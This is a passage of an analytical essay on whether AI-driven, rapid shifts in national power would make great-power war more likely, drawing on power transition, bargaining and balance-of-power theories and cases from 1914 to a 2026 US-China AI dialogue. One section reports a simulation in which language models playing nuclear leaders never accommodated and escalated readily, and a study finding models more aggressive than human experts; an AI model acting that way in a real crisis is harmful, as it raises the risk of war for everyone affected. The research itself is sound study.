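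The starting balance of power also seems to matter. *Unfair fights* extends the bargaining model and concludes that preventive conflict is more likely when the two states start further apart, partly because a strong state loses less by attacking a weak one. Preventive conflict would then be more likely between a superpower and a small state close to a nuclear weapon than between two near-equals. If that is right, preventive war between the United States and China is less likely than the size of the possible shift in power suggests.

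The theory also predicts that wars caused by commitment problems will tend to be long, since a state that fights because it cannot trust future promises has little reason to stop before its rival is crushed. Powell cites a count of 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985, which lasted about 15 months on average. Only 13 lasted three years or more. In *Logics of War* (2013), Alex Weisiger found that wars tended to be longer and deadlier when they followed large shifts in relative strength. Commitment problems may therefore account for a small share of wars but a large share of the deaths.

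States have fought only about a hundred wars with each other since 1816, and few involved two great powers. None involved a growth gap as large as those in the faster AI projections. Statistics on these wars can support the idea that expected shifts in power raise the risk of war, but they cannot show how fast a shift would have to be for bargaining between great powers to fail.

### Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941

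Germany's decision for war in 1914 is the standard example of preventive war between great powers. That spring Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the foreign secretary that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight before then. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40 percent by 1917, and was using French loans to build railways that would bring its troops to the German border sooner. Germany's war plan depended on beating France before Russia was ready, so faster Russian mobilisation threatened it.

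German leaders had this fear even though, by Maddison's estimates, Germany's economy grew faster than Russia's between 1870 and 1913, at 2.8 percent a year compared with 2.4 percent. They worried that Russia would turn more of its latent power into an army, which they expected within about three years.

The political scientist Jack Levy notes that a state that wants a preventive war may prefer to provoke its rival rather than attack first, so that the rival takes the blame. In 1914, for example, German leaders insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. Levy adds that a state may attack preventively even when its rival is not about to overtake it, because a limited shift in power can still weaken the state's bargaining position.

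The best evidence against this reading is that Germany stayed at peace in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. Germany could hardly have had a better moment to attack. Historians also disagree about how far German leaders wanted territory and prestige for their own sake, and how far they ended up in a larger war than they intended. Fear of Russia probably made them more willing to risk war in July 1914, but it probably wasn't enough to cause the war by itself.

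Germany also badly underestimated how much it would lose by fighting. Its plan allowed about six weeks to defeat France, but the war lasted more than four years. In the model, a declining state attacks when it *believes* it will lose little by fighting, so a plan for a quick victory can be as dangerous as a real shift in power.

Japan in 1941 faced a much faster shift. By the estimates Harrison reproduces, Japan made two-thirds as many munitions as the United States in 1940, less than half as many in 1941 and an eighth as many in 1943. Japanese naval planners estimated that their fleet was about 70 percent the size of the American fleet in late 1941 and would fall to 30 percent by 1944.

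The United States had also cut off oil exports that summer, after Japan moved into southern Indochina. Japan got most of its oil from America and had at most two years of reserves. A deal was possible in principle, since Japan could have withdrawn from China and bought oil again. General Tojo, who became prime minister in October, argued that giving in over China would put Manchuria and then Korea at risk. This is almost exactly the commitment problem, since Japan would have been conceding to a country that was about to become much stronger and could then demand more.

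But the simple model doesn't fully explain Japan's choice. In 1941 the United States was already likely to win a long war. If its chance of winning rose from, say, 0.8 to 0.95 in a year, the left side of Powell's test would be 0.10, well short of the 0.195 needed for war. A state that already expects to lose has less to gain by fighting sooner. Japan's leaders hoped that early victories would persuade the Americans to settle, which means they were either counting on a much less destructive war or misjudging American resolve.

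Some scholars see the same motive in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In *Putin's Preventive War* (2025), Barry Posen of MIT uses preventive war theory to explain the invasion, which came as Ukraine's army was improving with Western help. He acknowledges that historians will argue over whether strategy or nationalist ideology explains more. They can't settle this yet because the records that would show what Russian leaders expected are still closed.

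### American restraint before 1949 and 1964

The United States twice faced a communist rival that was about to get nuclear weapons, and did not attack either time. Before 1949, the United States was the only nuclear power, and the Soviet Union was widely expected to build a bomb eventually. Stephen Van Evera, in *Causes of War*, calls such a period a window of opportunity.

Attacking the Soviet Union before it had a nuclear bomb was less attractive than it looks now. The United States had few bombs, and the Soviet army could still have advanced into Western Europe, so an attack would have been costly and might not have won the war. The United States also seemed to have more time than it did. In mid-1949 the CIA thought the Soviets would most likely test their first bomb in 1953, but they tested it in August 1949.

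These reasons grew weaker soon afterwards. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand warheads and the Soviet Union had far fewer. President Eisenhower privately wondered whether he had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment, but he decided against it. Truman's government had rejected the idea in 1950, when the Air Force suspended the head of its war college for advocating it in public. NSC-68, a policy paper that year calling for a huge American military build-up, argued that a surprise attack would not make the Soviet Union surrender and would be repugnant to many Americans.

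The formula has no separate term for moral revulsion. An analyst could count it as a cost of war, but then almost any outcome would fit the theory, because the analyst could always say that leaders who held back must have thought war too costly. The Soviet case is therefore evidence that a state can let a large shift happen, but only weak evidence that it did so for Powell's reasons.

China's case is easier to explain. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping China's nuclear programme, possibly by force. Khrushchev was not interested. State Department analysts concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power very little, since China would be unable to hit the United States for years and would be destroyed if it tried. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked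 American attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. The expected shift was small, a strike would only have delayed it, and a war with China might have drawn in the Soviet Union. Given those beliefs, Powell's test also implies that the United States would not attack.

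## Power transition and balance-of-power theories when change takes months

The bargaining model covers two states and the deals they could make. Older theories are meant to explain war and peace among all the great powers, and most rely on processes that have usually taken years, such as a rising state growing resentful or a coalition forming against it. If power shifted within months, some of these processes could not finish in time, and predictions that depend on them would fail.

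### Power transition theory and its tests

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed power transition theory in *World Politics* (1958). He described international politics as a pyramid, with the dominant state at the top and the other great powers just below. The dominant state has set up the international order to suit itself and its friends. Its challenger is a large country that industrialised after the dominant state had shared out the benefits of that order, and that gets less than it thinks it deserves. War is most likely when the challenger nears parity with the dominant state.

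Balance-of-power theory is nearly the reverse of power transition theory. It holds that roughly equal strength keeps the peace and that a state that gets far ahead is likely to attack weaker ones. Organski and Kugler compared the two theories in *The War Ledger* (1980). They thought an imbalance was safer and that the weaker side was the likely aggressor.

The two theories therefore conflict on a common AI scenario, in which the United States pulls away from everyone else. Under Organski's theory, a wider American lead should make a great war less likely, while under balance-of-power theory it should alarm every other state. If China used AI to catch up instead, Organski's theory would give more reason to worry.

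Organski and Kugler tested their idea on the strongest states between 1860 and 1975. They measured power by total national output, divided the years into periods of about two decades, and counted two states as equal if the weaker had at least 80 percent of the stronger one's output. For the leading contenders, they found this:

| Position of the two states | Periods without a major war | Periods with one |
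|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Equal, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

Every major war among the contenders came while one was overtaking the other, but half of the overtakings were peaceful. This result is suggestive at best, because the sample is tiny and a single world war can account for several of its entries. It also changed the theory, since Organski had expected in 1958 that the challenger would attack before it caught up, but in the data wars started afterwards.

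Organski thought a fast rise was more dangerous than a slow one, because the leading country would have little time to adjust and the challenger's leaders might become overconfident. The 1980 study could not properly test this because it used twenty-year periods, which are too long to distinguish an overtaking that took three years from one that took fifteen.

Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama repeated the test in 1988 with a larger set of great powers and again found that war tended to follow overtaking. Kim and Morrow (1992) built a mathematical model of a rising and a declining state, then compared it with the record of the great powers. They found no sign that faster shifts were more likely to end in war. In their model, a rising state is more willing to fight if it dislikes the status quo, tolerates risk and expects small losses from war. Parity has no special importance in the model, so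 a predictable rise to 70 percent of the leader's strength should affect the rising state's demands in the same way as a rise to 130 percent.

None of these studies covers a shift nearly as fast as the AI projections describe. The widest growth gap any challenger sustained against the United States for two decades was about 5 percentage points, so a finding that speed made no difference applies to gaps up to roughly that size.

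Kim and Morrow also doubt that grievances can build up for decades and then cause a great war, because if everyone can see a state rising, others should meet its demands gradually as it grows. This criticism is persuasive for a slow, predictable rise but weaker for a sudden one, since a government that once took ten years to grant a modest concession would have to grant several large ones in a year or two. Unmet demands could therefore build up during a fast shift, even if Kim and Morrow are right that they should not during a slow one.

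Other critics reject more of the theory. Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, found little support for any of its main predictions. They argue that no state has managed to run the international system for long at the expense of the other major powers, that transitions are remarkably rare, and that wars have caused transitions more often than the reverse. DiCicco and Levy (1999) were less critical in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, judging that the research had mostly made progress. But they saw signs of decay in how it handled the timing of wars, who starts them, and how a transition leads to war, which are the parts anyone applying the theory to AI would need most.

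### How long a challenger stays near parity

Greve and Levy (2017), in *Power Transitions, Status Dissatisfaction, and War*, note that researchers in this tradition still put the start of parity at 80 percent of the dominant state's power. If the dangerous period runs from 80 to 120 percent, its length follows from the overtaking formula:

Years near parity = ln(1.2 / 0.8) / growth gap = ln(1.5) / growth gap

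| Growth gap (points a year) | Time between 80% and 120% | Comparable case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 45 years | Germany and Britain before 1914 |
| 2 | 20 years | United States and Britain, nineteenth century |
| 3 | 13.5 years | |
| 5 | 8 years | China and the United States, 1989–2008 |
| 30 | 16 months | Binder's automated economy, with all obstacles |
| 100 | 5 months | |

By Maddison's figures, Germany's economy reached 80 percent of Britain's in the early 1890s, so the two countries had been near parity for about twenty years when they went to war.

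Whether China and the United States have passed through the dangerous period also depends on how their economies are measured. At purchasing power parity, the period is over. China's economy was between 80 and 120 percent the size of the American economy from roughly 2010 to 2021, and the two countries did not fight. At market exchange rates, the period has not begun, because China has never reached 80 percent. It was at 64 percent in 2025, although a forecast that Greve and Levy cite put it level with the United States by 2027.

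A challenger could plan and start a war within 16 months. Hitler ordered plans for an attack on Poland in April 1939 and invaded that September. Admiral Yamamoto began to develop the attack on Pearl Harbor in January 1941, and Japan carried it out that December. But Germany and Japan already had the forces and a settled hostility to the existing order, so these cases don't show whether a challenger could also become dissatisfied in that time.

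Dissatisfaction with the existing order takes longer to develop. Greve and Levy studied Japan's 1894 war with China, which came 26 years after Japan began modernising rapidly. Japan resented China's control over Korea and its own low place in an East Asian order that China dominated, and it wanted Western countries to recognise it as a great power. Its leaders' beliefs about what Japan deserved changed as its strength grew. They chose not to fight in several earlier crises and went to war only after Japan had reached parity with China. A country that overtook its rival in a year would have little time for its outlook to change in this way, so if it attacked, it would probably be acting on grievances it already had.

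Researchers would also struggle to detect a state becoming dissatisfied with the international order. They usually infer dissatisfaction from a state's alliances or borrowing costs, but Greve and Levy find both measures unreliable even over decades. Alliances change slowly, and borrowing costs can rise because investors expect a war, even if the borrower is satisfied.

How much a short window reduces the danger of war depends on what causes the risk. If each year near parity carries the same chance of war, Organski and Kugler's result of five wars in ten periods of about twenty years implies a yearly risk of about 3.4 percent. The chance of war is then 37 percent over 13.5 years, less than 5 percent over 16 months, and little more than 1 percent over 5 months. But if the overtaking itself causes the risk, however long it takes, the chance stays at one half. Nobody can tell from the historical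 record which is right, because every overtaking in it was slow.

The speed of change affects which state has reason to attack. If a challenger's annual growth is 3 percentage points higher than the leader's, waiting two years makes it only 6 percent stronger relative to the leader. With a gap of 30 points, it becomes 82 percent stronger, so it has a strong reason to wait. The leader then has reason to attack before the challenger grows stronger, which is the preventive motive behind failed bargains. Power transition theory's claim that a resentful challenger starts the war therefore looks weakest when change is fast, even though the danger of war may be higher.

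A state can also become the strongest without using that strength. Carsten Rauch's *Beyond Peace and War* (2015) proposes adding a state's "will to power" to power transition theory, meaning how active the state is abroad, whether it has its own plan for the international order, and what means it would use to impose that plan. Rauch combines this with power and satisfaction to get eight possible situations. Only one is a war over the transition, and only one is a peaceful transition. In two others, a state rises to the top without trying to lead, as the United States did in the nineteenth century.

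A state could go through an AI boom just as passively, with its government preoccupied with unemployment. Rauch warns, though, that a dissatisfied state that passes up its chance may take it later. He also thinks scholars should ask whether the dominant state is content with the order it built. That seems wise, since the dominant state may be the one whose power jumps.

In 1958, Organski foresaw China's rise but did not claim that it would end in a war with the United States (Kim and Gates 2015, *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China*).

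### Critical points and hegemonic wars

In Charles Doran's *power cycle theory*, the danger comes when the trend in a state's relative power changes direction. A great power's share of the system's total strength tends to rise, peak and fall over several generations. Leaders get used to the trend and form plans and ambitions that assume it will continue. At a *critical point* the trend changes, and they find that their country's future is quite different from the one they prepared for. Doran's standard example is Germany before 1914. Its economy was still growing well, but its share of great-power strength had stopped rising because Russia was growing too.

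Doran and Wes Parsons tested this in 1980 with about 160 years of data. According to Joshua Goldstein's account, reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Power Transition School of Hegemonic Studies*, they found that wars were more likely to become extensive if they began in a critical period. The inflection points, where the pace of a rise or fall suddenly shifts, were more dangerous than the peaks and troughs. Goldstein was sceptical because he thought some of their methods were ad hoc.

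Faster relative growth would shorten the cycle. If a country keeps a constant growth gap over the rest of the world, its share of world output follows an S-shaped curve. The rise accelerates most sharply at a share of about 21 percent and begins to slow at 50 percent. Moving from 21 to 50 percent takes 44 years if the gap is 3 percentage points a year, a little over four years if it is 30 points, and 16 months if it is 100 points.

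Doran's idea probably becomes more relevant at such speeds, since expectations that leaders had formed over decades would be badly wrong almost at once. The first bend would be the worst, because leaders would have hardly any time to form new expectations before the later ones. But the statistical support for the idea is thin, and a government that had lived through one shock might also extrapolate more carefully.

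In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin studied the gap between a state's power and its standing. After a great war, the winner arranges territory, rules and prestige to match the distribution of power at the time. Prestige here means a reputation for power, which lets a state get its way without fighting. States then grow at different rates while the arrangements stay much the same. Gilpin thought the resulting mismatch had usually ended in a *hegemonic war*, a war over who leads the system, such as the Napoleonic Wars or the First World War.

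A power transition can in principle be peaceful. In Russia in Global Affairs' summary of the theory, the declining leader has to cede influence until the challenger's prestige matches its actual power. This takes time because the leader has to recognise the change, persuade its public and hand over positions that other countries also care about.

Suppose that a state's reputation runs ten years behind its real power. If the state grows 3 percentage points a year faster than its rival, its relative strength will be 1.35 times what people think it is. At 30 points, the factor is 20, so Gilpin's mismatch would be much larger. But reputations might adjust faster after a spectacular event, as the Soviet Union's did after Sputnik in 1957. In that case, many Americans overcorrected and came to believe in a Soviet missile lead that did not exist.

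Gilpin's diagnosis of a mismatch still applies when power shifts within months, but his remedy, gradual concession, needs slow change. His prediction that a great war follows is also harder to apply. Hegemonic wars used to settle which state was strongest, but nuclear states could not fight one to the end without destroying most of what they were fighting for.

### How quickly states balance

*Balancing* means arming or forming alliances to offset another state's power. In the traditional theory, as Organski and Kugler describe it, states rely mainly on making and breaking alliances because no state can increase its own strength much in the time available. AI might make this assumption false, since a country whose economy doubled every year or two would gain more from its own growth than from almost any ally.

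The record gives some idea of how long alliances have taken to form:

| Agreement | Event that prompted it | Concluded | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franco-Russian alliance | Germany let its treaty with Russia lapse, June 1890 | January 1894 | 3.5 years |
| Britain's agreement with France | German naval law, April 1898 | April 1904 | 6 years |
| Britain's agreement with Russia | German naval law, April 1898 | August 1907 | 9 years |
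| British guarantee to Poland | Germany occupied Prague, March 1939 | March 1939 | 16 days |
| Anglo-Soviet agreement | Germany invaded the Soviet Union, June 1941 | July 1941 | 20 days |
| North Atlantic Treaty | Communist takeover in Prague, February 1948 | April 1949 | 13 months |
| Finland joins NATO | Russia invaded Ukraine, February 2022 | April 2023 | 13 months |

The choice of starting event is partly arbitrary. The delay before the Franco-Russian alliance is 23 years if measured from German unification in 1871. Still, governments clearly moved much faster after an invasion or a coup than in response to a slow build-up. They might respond to an AI-powered attack within weeks but take years to respond to an AI-powered economic boom.

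Signing an alliance also does little by itself. Britain took 16 days to make its promise to Poland but had no way to defend it, and Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in about five weeks. Britain's agreement with Stalin was more useful because Britain and the Soviet Union already had large forces fighting Germany. NATO did not have a working military headquarters in Europe until 1951, two years after the treaty. Britain needed about two years to catch up with German munitions production in the late 1930s, and about as long to respond to Germany's battleship programme after 1909.

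Balancing has often failed even when states had plenty of time. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth and eight colleagues examined eight cases from more than 2,000 years of history, mostly outside modern Europe. They found no general tendency towards balance, and domination by a single state was about as common as a balance among several. Threatened states left one another to do the resisting, were unsure which state was the main threat, or failed to copy the reforms that had made the rising state strong.

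In ancient China, the state of Qin began its major reforms in the fourth century BC. Its rivals had more than a century to respond, and formed several coalitions against it. Qin broke these up with bribes and separate deals, then conquered the six remaining states one after another between 230 and 221 BC. Lack of time cannot explain the rivals' failure to balance against Qin. A slower AI transition would therefore not guarantee effective balancing, though a faster one would remove any chance that extra time might give states to balance.

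Xiaolin Duan argues that an established power struggles to identify its future challenger, particularly if the challenger accommodates it early on. A third country can also soften the rivalry. For example, the United States and China cooperated against the Soviet Union in the 1970s and 1980s, when China was beginning its rise. With AI, other governments might have only a few months to judge whether a company's new model was about to transform its country's strength or was just another good product.

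A new coalition would have little time to form. With a growth gap of 30 percentage points, a country with 25 percent of world output would equal everyone else combined after 3.7 years, about as long as the Franco-Russian alliance took to negotiate. With a gap of 100 points, it would take 13 months, the time between the Prague coup and the North Atlantic Treaty. These are upper estimates of the time available, because they assume that every other country would eventually join the coalition. Once the leader produced more than half of world output, even a complete coalition would be weaker in output, and some states would probably prefer to make terms with the leader.

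A nuclear state can protect itself from conquest without waiting for allies, as long as its own second-strike force survives. Fast shifts in power would therefore weaken balancing most for countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally.

When time is short, states have to use the alliances and forces they already have. Kim and Morrow found that researchers have to count allies' support when they measure a state's strength, and that a declining state's allies can delay the moment when a challenger really overtakes it. If allies raise the declining state's strength by 50%, the delay is ln(1.5) divided by the growth gap, which is 13.5 years at a gap of 3 percentage points a year but only 16 months at 30. A new alliance may not form soon enough to cause any delay when change is that fast.

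The safest prediction is that most alliances would look much the same at the end of a very fast shift as at the beginning, whether or not they still suited their members. This favours the United States, which has NATO, treaties with Japan and South Korea, and bases in both countries, while the Lowy Institute considers China's defence network a weak point. Slow change in alliances might also help the United States if its own power jumped. Balance-of-power theory implies that American allies should eventually worry about a partner that strong and move away from it, but they share weapons, intelligence and supply chains with the United States and could not replace these within a year.

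Alliances can also turn a small war into a large one. Kim and Morrow observe that the great general wars started small. The Thirty Years' War began with a revolt in Bohemia, the First World War with Austria's attack on Serbia, and the Second with Germany's attack on Poland. In their view, a power transition triggers the initial conflict, and linked disputes then draw in the other great powers. In 1914 the war spread in about a week, so this part of the theory doesn't depend on slow change. A clash over Taiwan during a rapid AI transition could spread through existing alliances just as quickly.

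### How quickly treaties and institutions adjust

States can also adjust to a shift in power by changing rules or making concessions. Britain's accommodation of the United States is the usual example. Between 1895 and 1903 it accepted American demands over Venezuela's border, a canal in Central America and the boundary of Alaska. By then the American economy had been larger than Britain's for more than twenty years, so Britain was slow both to start adjusting and to finish.

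International organisations can be slower still. IMF members agreed in 2010 to give China and other rising economies a larger share of votes, but the change did not take effect until January 2016, mainly because the US Congress took years to approve it. China's voting share rose to about 6 percent, although the country then produced about a sixth of world output at purchasing power parity.

The time needed to reach an arms control agreement varies more widely. President Johnson proposed talks on limiting missiles in January 1967, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement in May 1972. Over those five years and four months, relative power would shift by 17 percent if one country grew 3 percentage points a year faster than the other, and nearly fivefold if it grew 30 points faster. A ratio of forces chosen at the start of such talks might make little sense by the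 end. The Washington conference of 1921 and 1922 took only twelve weeks to set ratios for battleships, but the participants already knew what ships everyone had and wanted to save money. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty because it no longer accepted the smaller share.

Agreements that don't fix a ratio between the parties' forces are better suited to fast change. After the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union took eight months to agree on a direct communications link, which was useful regardless of which side was stronger.

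The United States and China have taken a similar first step on AI. After a summit between President Trump and President Xi in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November. They announced no limits on what either country could build, and the next day Trump said that the United States would not slow down.

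An earlier attempt shows how slowly such talks can move. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to discuss AI in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva six months later. In November 2024 the two presidents affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was useful, but the two sides took a year to agree on a single sentence that they had little reason to dispute. At a growth gap of 100 points, a challenger would go from 80 to 120 percent of the leader's power in less than half that time.

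### The case for a peaceful transition

T. V. Paul, a political scientist at McGill University, and three co-authors argue that the shift now under way could be more peaceful than past ones. *Understanding change in times of crises* (Paul, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of change. Different states can become the strongest, the rules can change, and, at a deeper level, companies and other private actors can gain power at the expense of states.

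They argue that nuclear deterrence makes a direct war between great powers too dangerous. European leaders before 1914 expected short wars and believed attackers had the advantage, whereas today's military technology favours defence. Smaller states have more influence than they used to. Governments can also resist a stronger state through *soft balancing*, the use of diplomacy, institutions and economic pressure without building a military alliance. They don't rule out a war over Taiwan, but doubt it would grow into a major war between the United States and China.

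Their main precedent is the end of the Cold War, which was both peaceful and very fast. That is good evidence against the idea that a rapid shift between nuclear powers must lead to war. But the shift happened because one side collapsed. That side kept its nuclear weapons, and its leaders had largely chosen not to use force to hold their empire together. A state that sees a rival pulling ahead quickly might be less restrained.

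The argument also relies on institutions, and their slowness is a problem. Soft balancing can start within months, as it did in 2002 and 2003, when France, Germany and Russia opposed the invasion of Iraq. Their opposition did not stop the United States, and soft balancing has generally worked by making a state's policies harder to carry out over time. Deterrence works without this delay because a government considering an attack today already has to fear retaliation.

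He and colleagues name one development that could change their conclusion: a foolproof offensive capability that only one great power or coalition had. They consider this unlikely soon because advanced technology spreads so quickly. But whether it spreads quickly enough depends on the pace of change. If military strength doubled every few months, even China's present lag in AI models could matter a great deal. They also treat American relative decline as inevitable, so their argument applies more to a slow loss of leadership than to a sudden American surge.

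Organski and Kugler disagreed with the first part of this case long before AI. They concluded that nuclear arsenals mattered less than people usually assume and had not changed the underlying structure of power. Great powers have not gone to war with each other in the decades since, which has made their conclusion harder to defend but cannot prove that nuclear weapons prevented such a war.

### A simulation with language models

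Since nobody can observe a great power being overtaken in months, researchers may want to simulate it. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Among other things, he wanted to know whether their play would match power transition theory's predictions about rising and declining states.

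Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included disputes over resources, tests of an alliance and fears of a first strike. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the program occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

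No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Deadlines cut Claude's win rate against the other models from 100% in open-ended games to a third, and raised GPT-5.2's from zero to three-quarters.

A rapid shift in power sets a kind of deadline for governments, but the experiment is very weak evidence that they would respond to one as the models did. The reversal between Claude and GPT-5.2 comes from only six games, three of each type. The invented states had no voters, generals or coalition partners who could refuse to go along, and losing a simulated city does a model no harm. The models' training data also presumably includes a good deal of writing on nuclear strategy, so play that resembles a theory may simply reflect that writing.

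Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, and highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Real states have accommodated rivals many times, as Britain did after 1895. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. For now, the simulations are better evidence of how AI advisers might behave in a crisis than of how states would.

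### Which predictions depend on speed

The table sorts the main predictions by what would happen to them if power shifted within months. The entries are judgements, because no great power has risen that fast through its own growth.

| Prediction | Theory | Effect of a very fast shift | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A challenger grows resentful as it rises, then attacks near parity | Power transition | Needs slow change | New grievances take years, and a fast riser gains by waiting |
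| States form new alliances to offset a rising power | Balance of power | Needs slow change | Alliances have usually taken a year or more without an attack to prompt them |
| Concessions and reformed institutions keep the peace | Gilpin; institutional adjustment | Needs slow change | Major treaties and reforms have often taken five years or more |
| A declining state attacks before its rival is stronger | Bargaining | Strengthens with speed | The state loses more by waiting a year |
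| Leaders misjudge their country's future position | Power cycle | Strengthens with speed | Old expectations go out of date sooner |
| A state's reputation lags behind its real power | Gilpin | Strengthens with speed | The same delay hides a larger change |
| Existing alliances and forces decide the outcome | Balance of power | Strengthens with speed | States have no time to build others |
| A satisfied rising state does not fight the leader | Power transition | Indifferent | It has no wish to overturn the order |
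| Small wars spread when linked disputes draw in other powers | Kim and Morrow's account of general wars | Indifferent | War can spread within days |
| Nuclear retaliation deters an attack on a state's survival | Deterrence | Indifferent while second-strike forces survive | The threat already exists |

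## Whether a state would attack to stop a rival's AI programme

Leaders decide whether to attack a rival based on how much power they expect it to gain, and their estimate may be far off. If they overlook a fast shift in power, they will not fight to stop it, but if they wrongly expect one, they might attack a country that was never going to pull ahead.

### How Britain noticed its decline

In *The Weary Titan* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Friedberg studied how British officials recognised their country's decline relative to the United States, Germany and Russia between 1895 and 1905. A few officials in separate departments saw the problem early, and their views spread slowly. Crises such as the Boer War of 1899 to 1902 mostly helped these officials win arguments they were already making. Friedberg compared this record with two ideas about how leaders learn of such changes, and neither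 fitted well. One was that leaders follow the balance of power closely and adjust as it moves. The other was that they keep their old beliefs until a defeat or crisis makes them think again.

British officials noticed naval decline fairly quickly because they counted battleships. Since 1889 Britain had aimed to have as many as the next two largest navies combined. By 1901 Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, had concluded that Britain could not also keep up with the United States, and he left the American fleet out of the comparison. The army had a similar problem in India, where generals wanted more than 100,000 reinforcements because Russian railways were approaching the Afghan border. The government never found the men, and in 1907 it made an agreement with Russia instead.

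Officials had no comparable count for the economy. American output had overtaken Britain's decades earlier, but nobody published regular figures for national output, and Britain held its first census of production only in 1907. When the colonial secretary Joseph Chamberlain began campaigning for tariffs in 1903, both sides argued largely from trade figures, which could support either case. The free-trade party won the 1906 election, but the country still did not agree on whether its economy was in decline.

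This is only one case, but it suggests that governments notice a shift soonest when a simple count bears on a decision they face. A government could hardly miss a rival's rapid progress on the many tests of AI, but Rendall and colleagues point out that these tests are imprecise and often misleading, and that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Test scores may therefore be more like Chamberlain's trade figures than battleship counts. Two governments could look at the same models and disagree about which country the models had made stronger.

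A clear measure might not calm a declining state either, because a threshold on it could make a gradual decline look like an emergency. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, ran a computer program that scored Soviet power against American power, set at 100. According to an American intelligence review from 1990, Soviet officials wanted a score of at least 60, but by 1984 the score had fallen to about 45. One source claimed that a score below 40 could lead to a Soviet first strike. No attack came, and historians dispute how seriously Soviet leaders took the program.

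### Burdette and Demelash's four variables

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), examines when such fears would lead to war. Its framework, as quoted in Import AI, has four variables: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

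They find an attack most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be rapid, and that the first country's lead will last. The lead's duration matters because a state can wait out a temporary disadvantage. If China expects to stay six to eight months behind, as it is now, it has much less reason to fight than if it expects never to catch up.

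Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote a chapter in Kreps and colleagues' collection, adds that China might prefer to be a "fast follower". It could copy the results of American companies' expensive early work and then use them more effectively. Attacking American laboratories would destroy research that China hoped to copy.

Governments' current beliefs seem to fall well short of the dangerous combination. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but his government has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that was sure AI would decide the balance of power would be unlikely to let its main rival buy the hardware. Rendall and colleagues also find little public evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence, though such evidence would not reveal secret plans.

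An attack is more tempting if it would delay the rival for years. Suppose that a country's AI computing capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year when an enemy destroys part of it. The time it needs to get back to its earlier level depends on whether new chips keep arriving as planned:

| Share of capacity destroyed | New chips arrive as planned | Growth restarts from what is left |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 months | 9 months |
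| 75% | 7 months | 18 months |
| 90% | 8 months | 30 months |

The shorter times are optimistic, since new chips also need buildings and electricity. But even very destructive strikes on data centres would delay the victim by only months unless the attacker also cut off its supply of chips. The victim would probably keep its researchers and copies of its trained models. A trailing state would also have to destroy more than a leading one. By Segal's figures for May 2025, China would have had to destroy four-fifths of American capacity just to reduce it to China's own level.

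The risk of nuclear war also makes an open attack less likely, because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and that a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but neither host country has nuclear weapons, and the strikes were part of an existing conflict with the United States.

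A state would lose much less by covert sabotage than by an open attack. Mueller notes that when a state would lose little by attacking, even a small chance of success may justify it. The risk of a major war could therefore be low while the risk of hacking, bribery or unexplained fires is high, although a small attack could escalate.

Leaders who think a conflict is coming anyway compare attacking now with fighting a war later, rather than with peace. The most likely reason for them to expect one is Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

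Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms, a finding repeated in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They think a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This fits their variables, because a state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do and might have better cyberweapons than its target, while a state trying to stop a rival's monopoly would have to act on a forecast against an opponent that was already ahead. The United States could therefore be the more likely attacker, and some analysts have begun to discuss American strikes on Chinese data centres in case China made a surprise breakthrough.

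Because beliefs about AI's power matter, people who advise governments face a problem that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes as a trap (*Import AI 430*, 2025). Policymakers who understand how powerful AI might become can prepare for it, but they may also decide it is worth attacking someone over. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential, but doubts that the American government could do much to lower expectations, because AI companies attract investment by raising them.

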